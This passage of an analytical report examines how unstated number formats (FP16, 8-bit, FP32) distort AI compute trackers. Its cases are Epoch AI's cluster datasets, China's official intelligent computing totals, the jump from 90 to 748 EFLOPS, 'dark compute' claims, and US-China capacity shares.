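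2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations

Using the V100's FP32 rate of 15.7 teraflops would give 1.0 × 10^21, one-eighth as much. Epoch AI explains its assumption, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

The rule would not work for facilities, though, because it predicts the training format, which need not be the format behind a quoted total.

### What the certainty labels cover

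Every cluster has a Certainty rating, which Epoch AI defines as how likely the cluster is to exist "as roughly as specified". The rating mainly concerns existence. Epoch AI says a cluster might get a high rating because an official government website released its details. This is good evidence that the cluster exists, but the details may not include the precision. A cluster can therefore be "Confirmed" even if its 16-bit figure is wrong by a factor of two.

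The models database uses similar labels to show how far an estimate may be from the true value. With 90% confidence, the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. A training estimate labelled "Likely" may therefore be ten times too high or too low, while the same label on a cluster means that the cluster probably exists.

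Epoch AI's example of a "Likely" compute estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty at a factor of four. That margin covers the eightfold gap between the V100's FP16 and FP32 rates if the estimate lies near the middle of the gap, but not if it lies at either end.

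The Quote and Note fields are more useful than the labels for checking precision. For Frontier, the quotation gives the number of nodes and says each has four MI250X GPUs, and the note shows the multiplication, 9,408 × 4 = 37,632 GPUs. A reader can look up the chip's rates and recalculate the performance in any numerical format. But only 88 clusters have a note, and Epoch AI says it estimates missing details "in many cases". It may have removed some notes on Chinese clusters along with their names.

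### From 825 entries to 470

Pilz and colleagues collected 825 entries. Before their analysis, they removed 99 marked "Exclude", 85 of them because their performance was below the inclusion threshold. They then removed 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that might cover more than one site, 15 with a certainty below "Likely" and 113 planned systems. That left 470, of which 389 began operating in 2019 or later.

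These steps don't exclude a cluster just because its precision is unknown, but the precision can still determine whether a cluster passes. In March 2025 the threshold was 2,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 exaflops in 8-bit. Suppose a site with H100s opened that month and its owner announced "3 exaflops". If that figure was dense FP16, the 8-bit peak would be 6 exaflops and the site would qualify, but if it was dense FP8, the site would be too small.

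Duplicates can also be hard to spot when sources use different precisions. Eos reaches 18.4 exaflops in sparse FP8 and 4.56 in dense FP16, so two articles that give these figures without the format might seem to describe two machines, and a tracker could count Eos twice.

The filter gives each entry a weight of one or zero. Pilz and colleagues tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if they put the chance above 25%, and the current documentation uses 20%. An entry with a 30% chance of being a duplicate has a 70% chance of being a separate machine, yet it adds nothing to the total. Giving it a weight of 0.7 would make the total more accurate on average, but it makes no sense to list 70% of a cluster in a ranking.

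Epoch AI recommends downloading a processed version of the dataset, which leaves out low-certainty rumours, possible duplicates and clusters that may span several sites. It also offers the raw version but does not recommend it. All 482 clusters in the June 2026 field list qualify for the standard analysis, so measuring how the filter affects a total requires the raw file.

### Anonymised Chinese records

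In its Chinese records, Epoch AI hides names, rounds numbers to one significant figure and removes links to sources. It did this to protect the sources, after reports that China had become less open because American think tanks were writing about its computing facilities. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

Rounding does the least damage to a national total. It can change one cluster's figure by up to a third, since 1.5 exaflops becomes 2 and 1.49 becomes 1. But some values go up and others down, so the errors mostly cancel out across many clusters.

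In Epoch AI's dataset, 196 of the 482 clusters have no source link, and most of those 196 are probably Chinese. Without the original announcement, outsiders cannot check whether it named a number format that Epoch AI overlooked, whether the total included a later building phase, or whether two records describe the same site. At least 145 clusters in the dataset have a chip count but no public chip type, so outsiders cannot calculate their peak performance from a datasheet either.

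Epoch AI could make these records easier to check by adding a field that states whether the precision came from the source, a chip count or an assumption. This would not expose its sources, because the field would not help anyone identify the site. Users could then calculate how much of China's total depends on assumptions about precision.

### Separate fields and probabilities

Epoch AI has marked its GPU clusters dataset as deprecated and directs users to its AI Data Centers database, which records where some values came from. The database gives the type and number of chips at a site, and a source field labels each as "Company disclosure" or "Estimate". For example, it lists 100,800 NVIDIA B300 chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2026, and marks both the type and the number as estimates. According to a note, slightly larger cooling units outside the building suggested servers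 that use more power.

The newer database mostly avoids the problem of unlabelled totals, because Epoch AI rarely starts from a quoted FLOP/s figure. It estimates a site's power from satellite images and permits, infers the likely chips from what the owner was buying at the time, and multiplies the number of chips by the dense 8-bit rate on the datasheet. The precision is therefore always the same, and the uncertainty is in the chips and the power instead. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for the power of the computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, but the database lists Abilene's capacity as a single number, 1,018,696 H100-equivalents, with no uncertainty interval.

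A tracker that relies on quoted totals could use similar source fields. It would store the number exactly as the owner or journalist gave it, the precision, whether the figure is sparse, and how the researcher knows the precision. The converted 16-bit value would go in a separate field. If the precision is unknown, the researcher would give each possible format a probability, as in the table's entries for the invented sites B and C.

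| Format behind the quoted total | Site B: probability | Site B: 16-bit peak | Site C: probability | Site C: 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6 |
| Dense 8-bit or sparse FP16 | 30% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 50% | 1 | 18% | 1.5 |
| FP32 | 0% | – | 2% | 89 |

The probabilities are judgements. Site B's owner uses the phrase "AI performance", which for H100 systems has tended to mean sparse FP8 and would be an odd way to describe an FP32 figure. There is no such clue for Site C, so FP32 stays in the table with a small probability.

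Three possible values for Site B and four for Site C make twelve combinations. For example, the chance that Site B's figure is for sparse 8-bit and Site C's is for dense FP16 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the total is then 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 exaflops. Ranking all twelve combinations by total gives a median of 12 exaflops and a 90% interval of 7.5 to 15. Assuming dense FP16 for both sites gave 15 exaflops, the top of this interval.

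The average is 12.8 exaflops, of which 1.8 comes from the 2% chance that Site C quoted an FP32 figure. The median is the safer figure to publish because raising that chance to 4% would increase the average to roughly 14 exaflops but leave the median at 12.

The result also depends on the other probabilities, but less than one might expect. If a second researcher ruled out FP32 and gave the other three rows equal probabilities at both sites, the median would fall to 10.5 but the interval would stay at 7.5 to 15.

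Keeping the quoted number separate makes it easy to add new evidence. Suppose someone finds a permit that limits Site C to 5 megawatts. Six exaflops in dense FP16 would take about 6,070 H100s and 8.5 megawatts, and more efficient chips were not yet on sale when the site opened in 2023. FP32 would need around 125 megawatts. Ruling out both formats raises the chance that the quoted figure is dense 8-bit or sparse FP16 from 30% to 62.5%. The median total drops to 9 exaflops and the interval narrows to 7.5 to 12 exaflops. The quoted "6 exaflops" stays in the database unchanged.

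### Trackers that publish intervals

Epoch AI's tracker of AI chip sales gives a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile for the H100-equivalents in each entry. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by a range of likely prices, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023. In a related dataset on the memory used in AI chips, it calculates the intervals from 10,000 simulations, each of which picks a random value for every uncertain input. The same method would suit a tracker of facilities, since a hundred sites with three possible number formats each have far too many combinations to list.

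Sales estimates can also be checked against the manufacturer's totals. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, and Epoch AI suggests possible reasons for the gap. No one publishes a comparable total for quoted exaflops, so a tracker of facilities would have to test its probabilities on sites whose precision became public later.

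The simulations would also be misleading if they picked each site's format independently. For example, suppose 100 sites like Site C each quote 6 exaflops, with a 50% chance that the figure is for dense FP16, 30% for dense 8-bit or sparse FP16, and 20% for sparse 8-bit. If the formats are picked independently, the errors mostly cancel out, and the 90% interval for the total is about 390 to 450 exaflops. But if all 100 owners follow the same unknown convention, the total is 600, 300 or 150 exaflops.

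The second case may be closer to the truth for sites whose owners report to the same government or copy the same manufacturer's brochure. A better simulation would first pick a convention for each group of owners and then let a few sites deviate from it.

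## How China's official computing totals depend on precision

The Chinese government publishes national totals for AI computing power several times a year, which the US government does not. Officials call this intelligent computing power (智能算力), and it includes GPUs and other chips that speed up AI work but not ordinary server processors or scientific supercomputers. China's industry ministry reported 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 and 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. If both figures are taken literally, the country's AI capacity grew more than eightfold in three months.

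### Who publishes the totals

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces figures at press conferences and at an industry event, the China Computing Power Conference. The National Data Administration, a government agency set up in 2023, includes them in its annual report on the country's digital development. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, calculates its own totals and has published its method.

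The market research firm IDC produces an estimate with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Inspur had the largest share of the world's AI server market in 2021, according to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), so it benefits if customers expect demand to keep growing. That is a reason for some caution about the forecasts, but less about the figures for past years.

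### Counting shipments or counting facilities

CAICT estimates the country's computing power from sales. The formula in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) is:

computing power = sum over the last six years of (units shipped in the year × average performance per unit that year)

A server usually stays in service for six years. The formula's unit for general computing is a server. For AI, it was an accelerator chip in the 2021 edition and an AI server in the 2022 edition. CAICT takes supercomputers mainly from the Top500 and a similar Chinese ranking, and leaves out personal computers, phones and edge devices. The formula counts a server in a warehouse the same as one that runs all day.

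MIIT instead counts the capacity of computing infrastructure, such as data centres and AI computing centres, which gives lower totals. For 2021, CAICT reports 140 EFLOPS on the infrastructure side and 202 EFLOPS on the equipment side. For 2023, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), a later edition of the study, gives 230 and 435 EFLOPS respectively.

It is less clear how MIIT calculates its total. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines the total as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing power, and lists better data collection and standards for measuring computing power among its tasks. The 2024 total, 280 EFLOPS, also appears in the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* (2025), a national survey with about 14,400 valid samples. But the survey mainly covers how much data organisations produce, store and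 use, so the computing total may come from elsewhere.

The two ways of counting also give different shares for AI. CAICT put intelligent computing power at two-thirds of its equipment total in 2023, while MIIT's target for that year was 25%. The table gives the totals up to 2024 in EFLOPS. IDC's 2023 figure is calculated from its 2024 figure and growth rate.

| Year | Publisher and scope | Total | Intelligent | Format |
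|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CAICT, equipment | 135 | 56 | FP32 |
| 2021 | MIIT, infrastructure | 140 | – | not stated |
| 2021 | CAICT, equipment | 202 | 104 | FP32 |
| 2023 | MIIT, infrastructure | 230 | – | not stated |
| 2023 | CAICT, equipment | 435 | about 290 | probably FP32 |
| 2023 | IDC and Inspur | – | 417 | FP16 |
| 2024 | MIIT, infrastructure | 280 | 90 | FP32 for the total |
| 2024 | IDC and Inspur | – | 725 | FP16 |

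### Which formats the totals use

CAICT gives general computing power in FP32, and converts intelligent and supercomputing power to FP32 before adding them up. Its method notes don't give the conversion ratio. The ratio matters because the H100 is almost fifteen times as fast in FP16 as in FP32 on its datasheet, while adjusting only for bit length would give a factor of two.

CAICT probably calculated China's intelligent computing power by dividing 16-bit rates by a fairly small number. It reported a total of 104 EFLOPS for 2021 and counted just over 500,000 AI servers shipped in six years, which makes about 200 teraflops per server. That is more than the FP32 peak of high-end servers of the time, which was 156 teraflops with eight A100s and 126 with eight V100s, and many AI servers hold fewer or slower chips. If CAICT had divided by eight, the average server would have needed about 1,600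 teraflops in FP16, well above the 1,000 that eight V100s deliver.

MIIT's action plan does not state a format, but it equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs, or 2 teraflops per CPU. CAICT's FP32 total for general computing in 2021 was 95 EFLOPS from 19.6 million servers. That is 4.8 teraflops per server, or 2.4 per CPU if each server has two. The two per-CPU figures are close, so the plan's EFLOPS are probably FP32 too.

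The National Data Administration's annual report on digital development, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives China's 2024 computing total as 280 EFLOPS and adds "FP32" in brackets. The summary of the previous edition, *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), gives a total of 230 EFLOPS without a numerical format.

The 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power has no precision label. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) attributes both this figure and the 280 EFLOPS total to MIIT, and describes the 90 as over 30% of the 280. If the ministry calculated its total at the same precision throughout, as CAICT does, the 90 must be FP32 too.

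IDC counts in 16-bit precision, but news reports of its estimate tend to omit this. Gu (2025) gives 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, 74.1% more than the year before, without stating the precision.

### From 90 to 748

*The Computing Power Industry Enters a New Stage of High-Quality Growth* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) reports the 748 figure from MIIT. If it were measured at the same precision as the 90 figure, China would have added 658 EFLOPS in three months. That would take 9.8 million H100s if both figures were in FP32, but NVIDIA had shipped only 4 million chips of that generation outside China by October 2025. Even in FP16, it would take about 665,000 H100s, more than three times the size of xAI's Colossus, and China is barred from buying them.

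The next figure makes such a burst of construction even less likely. At the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, MIIT's vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June, only 40 more than three months earlier, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). MIIT's own target is another reason to doubt the burst. The action plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it intelligent computing, or 105 EFLOPS. The ministry would have reached seven times that target by the end of March, nine months early.

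The simplest explanation is that the ministry switched from FP32 to FP16. The table converts the 90 EFLOPS to FP16 using four different factors and shows how much China's capacity would have changed in the first quarter of 2025 under each.

| Conversion from FP32 to FP16 | Factor | 90 EFLOPS becomes | Change to 748 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit length only | 2 | 180 | 4.2 times as much |
| V100 datasheet | 8.0 | 717 | +4% |
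| H100 datasheet | 14.8 | 1,330 | −44% |
| A100 datasheet | 16 | 1,440 | −48% |

The V100's factor gives 717 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, almost the same as IDC's 725, and growth of 4% in the first quarter, close to the second quarter's 5%. A change of precision alone can therefore explain the whole gap.

The exact match may be a coincidence, though. By 2024, much of China's stock probably consisted of newer NVIDIA chips, with a ratio of 15 or 16, and Chinese chips, whose specifications are often incomplete. CAICT's server numbers suggest that it used a factor below eight.

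A change of scope could account for part of the gap. If intelligent computing made up the targeted 25% of MIIT's 230 EFLOPS in 2023, it came to 58 EFLOPS. CAICT's equipment count gives about 290, five times as much, and both figures seem to be in FP32. IDC's figure for the same year, 417 in FP16, is only 1.4 times CAICT's. On these numbers, most of the sevenfold difference between MIIT and IDC came from what they counted, and little from the number format.

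If MIIT changed both the format and the scope in early 2025, a factor of two for the format and four for the scope would also give a factor of eight. Its rack counts don't suggest a sudden widening of scope: China had over 8.1 million standard racks in use in 2023, 10.43 million in early 2025 and 10.85 million in June 2025. But the ministry could have kept the same list of facilities and changed how it estimates the chips inside them.

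Under either explanation, the hardware did not grow eightfold. Which explanation is right matters to anyone reusing the ratio, for example to convert a province's FP32 total to 16-bit. Multiplying by eight is reasonable if only the format changed, but the result is four times too high if the format accounts for a factor of two and the scope for the rest.

### The 35% share

People's Posts and Telecommunications News also reports that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of the country's total computing power. The total would then be 2,137 EFLOPS, with 1,389 from general computing and supercomputers. Three months earlier, those two totalled 190 EFLOPS. According to Gu, general computing power grew by 20.6% in all of 2024, so it cannot have grown sevenfold in a quarter.

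The table shows what share the 748 would have under different assumptions, with other computing power held at its level from the end of 2024.

| How the total is calculated | Intelligent | Other | Total | Intelligent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 748 | 1,389 | 2,137 | 35% |
| Everything in FP32 | 102 | 190 | 292 | 35% |
| Intelligent in FP16, the rest in FP32 | 748 | 190 | 938 | 80% |
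| Everything in FP16, with the rest running twice as fast | 748 | 380 | 1,128 | 66% |

Someone probably combined an amount in FP16 with a share calculated in FP32. If the 35% share is genuine, the same quarter had 102 EFLOPS in FP32 and 748 in FP16, which gives a second estimate of the ministry's conversion factor, 7.3. But 35% is also the action plan's target for 2025, and a journalist may have taken it from there.

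The same article cites the National Data Administration as saying that the eight hubs of "East Data, West Computing", a programme to build data centres where land and electricity are cheap, had 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, 80.8% of it intelligent. Their 174 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power is almost twice the national figure of 90 for the end of 2024, so the two can't be in the same unit. Measured against the national figure of 748, the hubs would have 23% of China's intelligent computing power and 22% of the rest. The agency may therefore have added FP16 and FP32 figures together, as in the third row of the table. However, a share of less than a quarter seems low for hubs that include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, unless the figure covers only designated clusters.

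The article's figures for single sites are easier to check. China Telecom added 2 EFLOPS to a centre in Wuhan with 300 servers, or 6.7 petaflops per server. Each server would need a hundred H100s to reach that in FP32. With eight chips per server, each chip would provide 0.83 petaflops, which is plausible in 16-bit. A cluster in Qingyang, in the Gansu hub, has over 50 EFLOPS. If that figure were in FP32, the cluster would provide more than half of China's 90 EFLOPS with only 31,000 of the country's 10.43 million racks.

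Provincial totals are harder to interpret. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 of intelligent computing power. If the intelligent computing figure is FP16, Jiangsu has about 4% of the national figure for that date. That is barely more than an equal share among 31 provinces and regions, although Jiangsu ranks second on a national index of computing power. If the figure is FP32 and the conversion factor to FP16 is eight, Jiangsu has a third of the national figure, which is far too much. The index may reflect things other than capacity, in which case FP16 is the better reading.

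### How the press reported the increase

Reports that use a single data series give reasonable growth rates. Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* (2025) headlines IDC's figure of over 70% growth in 2024, which compares two IDC totals. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives a rate that matches IDC's forecast of 43%.

People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported MIIT's figure of 748 under a heading about a "surge" in capacity and did not mention the earlier figure of 90 or a number format. It then cited IDC's forecast of 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025 as an increase of over 40%. A reader who had seen the 90 in China Daily in May and the 788 in August would have calculated growth of 776% in six months, and could not have told from these articles that the unit had probably changed.

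Mixing MIIT and IDC figures did less harm, because by then the two were close. IDC (2025) forecast growth of 46.2% a year between 2023 and 2028, reaching 2,781.9 EFLOPS in 2028. Assuming steady growth during 2025, its forecast implies about 870 EFLOPS in June, 10% more than MIIT's 788. The small gap supports the view that MIIT's figure was in FP16 by then.

### The figures since 2025

The table shows MIIT's and the National Data Administration's figures for intelligent computing power, and whether the announcements and news reports give a format.

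| Date | EFLOPS | Published by | Format given |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | None, but the 280 total is in FP32 |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | None |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | None in a report of the speech, FP16 in an analyst's article |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | FP16 in Chinese, none in English |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | None |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | FP16 in Chinese, none in English |
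| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | None |

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the June 2025 figure as "788 EFLOPS (FP16)". The ministry's later announcement, reported by Xinhua (2026), indirectly confirms this precision. It put the June 2026 total at 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, up 177% in a year. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives a June 2025 total of 789 EFLOPS, so the ministry also treats the 788 as an FP16 figure.

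Translations sometimes omit the number format. The English report from the state news agency, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), gives the same number without "FP16". For the end of 2025, Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives 1.59 million petaflops in FP16, while Global Times (2026) gives the same figure without the format.

The National Data Administration's headline figures for 2024 and 2025 are also not comparable. The 2024 figure, 280 EFLOPS, was total computing power in FP32, while the 2025 figure, 1,590 EFLOPS, was intelligent computing power in FP16. The nearly sixfold difference reflects these changes in coverage and precision as well as any growth in capacity.

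Global Times also reports that a national platform can schedule 110,000 petaflops, or 110 EFLOPS, for users. That is about 7% of China's intelligent computing power if the figure is in FP16, but more than half if it is in FP32 and each FP32 operation counts as eight FP16 operations.

Even with one format throughout, the series has an odd jump. It rose by 5% in the second quarter of 2025, then doubled in the following six months, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS, and afterwards grew by 16% to 18% a quarter. The 802 EFLOPS added in those six months equal the FP16 performance of about 811,000 H100s. IDC had expected a total of only 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year. The number of racks rose by 27% in the same period, to 13.73 million, so the average rack would have become 1.6 times as powerful.

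China may well have installed many AI chips in those months. But the figures before and after the jump come from different agencies, and the government was extending its monitoring of computing facilities. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT announced nationwide monitoring in September 2026. Existing facilities counted for the first time would look like growth, and the published totals don't separate them from new installations.

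Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for March 2026 without stating its precision. The total fits smoothly between the FP16 figures before and after it, so it is almost certainly FP16 as well.

The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS is the most ambiguous. It comes from MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If the target is in FP16, capacity has to grow by about 40% a year from June 2026. If officials end up counting in FP8, and China's chips run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS would already count as 4,370, and growth of 20% a year would be enough.

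A change to FP8 is quite possible by then. The Henan provincial government's page quotes Chen Zhi, an engineer at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, as saying that FP8 doubles computing efficiency. DeepSeek had just announced that the FP8 variant it uses was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Chip makers will want to advertise FP8 rates, and a government with a target to meet will have a reason to use them.

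### "Dark compute"

In April 2026, The Star ran a South China Morning Post article, *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, that compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500 list of supercomputers. The article describes the ministry's figure as more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the list, and mentions experts who suspect a "dark pool" of unreported computing power.

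According to the article, the two are not directly comparable. The Top500 ranks single machines by measured 64-bit speed, while the ministry adds up computing capacity across the country in FP16. The ratio of 6,000 implies that China's systems on the list totalled about 0.3 exaflops. Chinese owners had stopped submitting their best machines years before.

The article then adjusts the 1,882 EFLOPS to the Top500's standard and arrives at 120 to 230 exaflops. It does not explain the calculation, but the range corresponds to dividing by about 16 and about 8, the ratios of FP16 to FP32 speed on the A100 and the V100. The datasheets give a ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed of 16 for the V100. For the A100 and the H100, that ratio is about 15 or 16 if the tensor cores do the 64-bit work and about 30 if the general cores do.

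Dividing 1,882 by these ratios gives roughly 60 to 130 exaflops, so the lower end of the article's range is reasonable as a 64-bit peak, but the upper end is about twice what NVIDIA's chips could reach. A measured result would be lower than the peak. If all of China's capacity consisted of H100s that performed as well as those in Microsoft's Eagle, at 39 teraflops each, it would total 74 exaflops. The real figure could be much smaller, because chips designed only for AI may have hardly any 64-bit performance.

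In October, *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* (Eadline, 2023) examined reports that China had 197 exaflops and wanted 300 by 2025. The whole Top500 had 5.24 exaflops at the time, so reaching 197 would have taken about 18,000 average Top500 machines. At the price of the US supercomputer El Capitan, the extra 100 exaflops would have cost $30 billion. Addison Snell, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, suggested to Eadline that the figures probably used a shorter format than 64-bit and included the data centres of large internet companies. The National Data Administration labelled the 2024 total as FP32, which supports Snell's suggestion about the format.

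Eadline also distinguishes aggregate performance, the combined total for many separate machines, from what one machine achieves on a real problem. Converting 1,882 EFLOPS to FP64 does not produce a Top500 score, because nobody can run one problem on all of China's data centres at once.

In June 2026, the LineShine supercomputer joined the Top500 with 2.198 exaflops, which raised China's total on the list from about 0.3 to about 2.5 exaflops. Dividing the same 1,882 EFLOPS by the new total lowers the supposed "dark compute" ratio from 6,000 to 750.

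## How undisclosed precision affects comparisons between countries

The US government doesn't publish a national compute total, as China does, so most comparisons rely on the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the 16-bit performance in that dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The dataset covers only the clusters the researchers could find, which hold an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity.

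People often leave out that limit when they quote the numbers. IFP, a US think tank, applies the 75% to all AI compute worldwide. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more careful when they compared countries using Epoch AI's data. They called the Chinese figures lower-bound estimates and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

China's share is smaller in a later copy of the dataset. *Compute Power by Geography*, a Visuals for Humans web page that maps the clusters, puts the US at 77.6% of 16-bit performance and China at 10.8%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because Epoch AI gives no coverage estimate for any date after March 2025.

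### Two ratios from the same clusters

Pilz and colleagues also give national totals in two units. American clusters had 910 EFLOPS in 16-bit, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Chinese clusters had 190 EFLOPS, or 110,000. The American lead is 4.8 to 1 in the first unit and 7.7 to 1 in the second. (The paper's text says "almost 9 times", which its own figures don't support.)

The ratios differ because the H100-equivalent measure halves the compute of any cluster with no recorded 8-bit rate above its 16-bit rate. Dividing China's 190 EFLOPS by the H100's 16-bit rate gives 192,000 H100s. China's total in H100-equivalents is 43% lower than that, while the US total is only 8% lower by the same comparison.

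If every affected cluster lost exactly half, the affected clusters accounted for about 85% of China's 16-bit performance and about 15% of the US's. Because the published totals are rounded, the Chinese figure could be from 77% to 94%. Some of these clusters may use chips without a fast 8-bit mode. But Chinese sources often give a total with no chip type, and entering such a total as 16-bit would have the same effect.

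If this explains most of the loss, the American lead depends on which precision the owners quoted. If they quoted 16-bit totals, the 16-bit comparison is right, the H100-equivalent figures wrongly halve their clusters' compute, and the lead would be near 4.8 to 1. If they quoted dense 8-bit totals, the H100-equivalent figures are right, the 16-bit figures are double what they should be, and the lead would be near 7.7 to 1.

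### How much of China the dataset covers

Pilz and colleagues estimated their coverage of China by dividing the 16-bit performance of the Chinese clusters they had found by IDC's estimate for the whole country. The result was 14% in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. They think the true coverage is somewhat higher, because IDC also counts computing power outside the dataset's definition of an AI supercomputer.

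They found no reliable totals for other countries, so their worldwide estimate relies partly on chip counts. Public estimates suggest that makers had produced 9.6 to 13.1 million AI chips, and the dataset contains 1.2 million of them, or 9% to 12.5%. Chip counts don't depend on number format, but the Chinese estimate can be wrong if either of its two FLOP/s figures is in a different format from the one assumed.

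The table shows how the 2024 result would change, using the H100's ratios between formats. Totals are in 16-bit EFLOPS.

| Assumption about the 2024 figures | Dataset | IDC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in FP16, as published | 146 | 725 | 20% |
| Half of the dataset's total is really dense 8-bit | 110 | 725 | 15% |
| Half of the dataset's total is really FP32 | 1,151 | 725 | 159% |
| IDC's total is really dense 8-bit | 146 | 363 | 40% |
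| IDC's total is really FP32 | 146 | 10,700 | 1.4% |

IDC states FP16, so the last two rows could mislead only readers who take the number from a press report. The dataset is more doubtful. In 2024 its Chinese total grew 3.5-fold while IDC's grew 1.7-fold, so coverage doubled in a year. Pilz and colleagues may have found more of the large new clusters, but entering some 8-bit totals as 16-bit would also have raised coverage. The 190 EFLOPS of March 2025 is 25% of the industry ministry's 748 for the same month, above the 10–20% range.

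Dividing each country's total by its coverage to correct the country shares does not help for China, because 146 EFLOPS divided by 20% just gives IDC's figure of 725 EFLOPS again. Any precision error in the dataset cancels out, but any error in IDC's figure remains.

For the US, only the general coverage estimate of 10–20% is available. Dividing 910 EFLOPS by that estimate gives 4,550 to 9,100 EFLOPS, about 6 to 12 times the ministry's 748. The plain ratio of the shares, 5 to 1, is below this range, so the dataset probably understates the gap.

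### Changing the format of half of China's figures

How far could the shares themselves move? Take the 75, 15 and 10 as points, and suppose that half of China's 15 rests on unlabelled totals that someone read as 16-bit. This is only an illustration, as nobody has published the real proportion. If *u* is the number of doubtful points and *f* is the factor that converts them to their true 16-bit value, then:

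China's share = (15 − *u* + *f* × *u*) ÷ (100 − *u* + *f* × *u*)

With *u* = 7.5, the results are as follows.

| True format of the doubtful half | Factor *f* | China's points | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit, as recorded | 1 | 15 | 15% | 75% |
| Dense 8-bit | 0.5 | 11.25 | 12% | 78% |
| Sparse 8-bit | 0.25 | 9.4 | 10% | 79% |
| FP32 on V100s | 8.0 | 67 | 44% | 49% |
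| FP32 on H100s | 14.8 | 118 | 58% | 37% |

Mistaking 8-bit figures for 16-bit overstates China's share by three to five points, but mistaking FP32 figures for 16-bit understates it by much more. In the FP32 case, China's true share would be 44% if the chips were V100s, not far behind the US, and 58% if they were H100s, well ahead of it.

Chip supply makes the last row implausible. Half of China's 190 EFLOPS is 95 EFLOPS, which would require 1.4 million H100s in FP32, seven times as many as xAI's Colossus had. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies that China had legally imported or made only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, nine months later. Its median estimate for chips smuggled up to the end of 2024 adds 159,000.

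The 1.4 million would also be in clusters that are supposed to be a small sample of the country. If the dataset covers at most 20% of China's compute, the whole country would have at least 7.6 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at just over 15 million in January 2026. Even without the 20% estimate, the clusters in the dataset alone would have twice the compute that IDC gives for all of China.

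A smaller FP32 error is harder to exclude. If one of China's 15 percentage points were in FP32, China's share would rise to 25%. One point is about 12 EFLOPS, or 181,000 H100s in FP32, which is within what China could have obtained. A single site of that size would have been almost as large as Colossus, but ten sites of 18,000 chips each would attract less attention. National supply figures aren't enough to rule this out, so a researcher would have to check each site's power and cost.

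### Which errors cancel

Independent precision errors mostly cancel in a country's share, as they do in a total, but errors from a shared convention do not. Suppose that the 7.5 doubtful points come from 50 clusters of equal size, and that each owner was equally likely to quote 16-bit or dense 8-bit. China's share would almost certainly lie between 13.0% and 13.8%, with an average of 13.4%. If one government convention had determined all 50 figures, the share would be either 15% or 11.7%. A database that enters every unlabelled total as 16-bit would show 15% in every case.

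The assumption that the clusters are equal in size is optimistic. At the end of 2021, one supercomputer, Sunway OceanLight, provided almost a third of the 18.8 EFLOPS of 16-bit performance that the dataset listed for China. China's share of the dataset peaked at about 40% soon afterwards, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of low coverage. With so few large machines, a mistake about one is unlikely to be offset by mistakes about the others.

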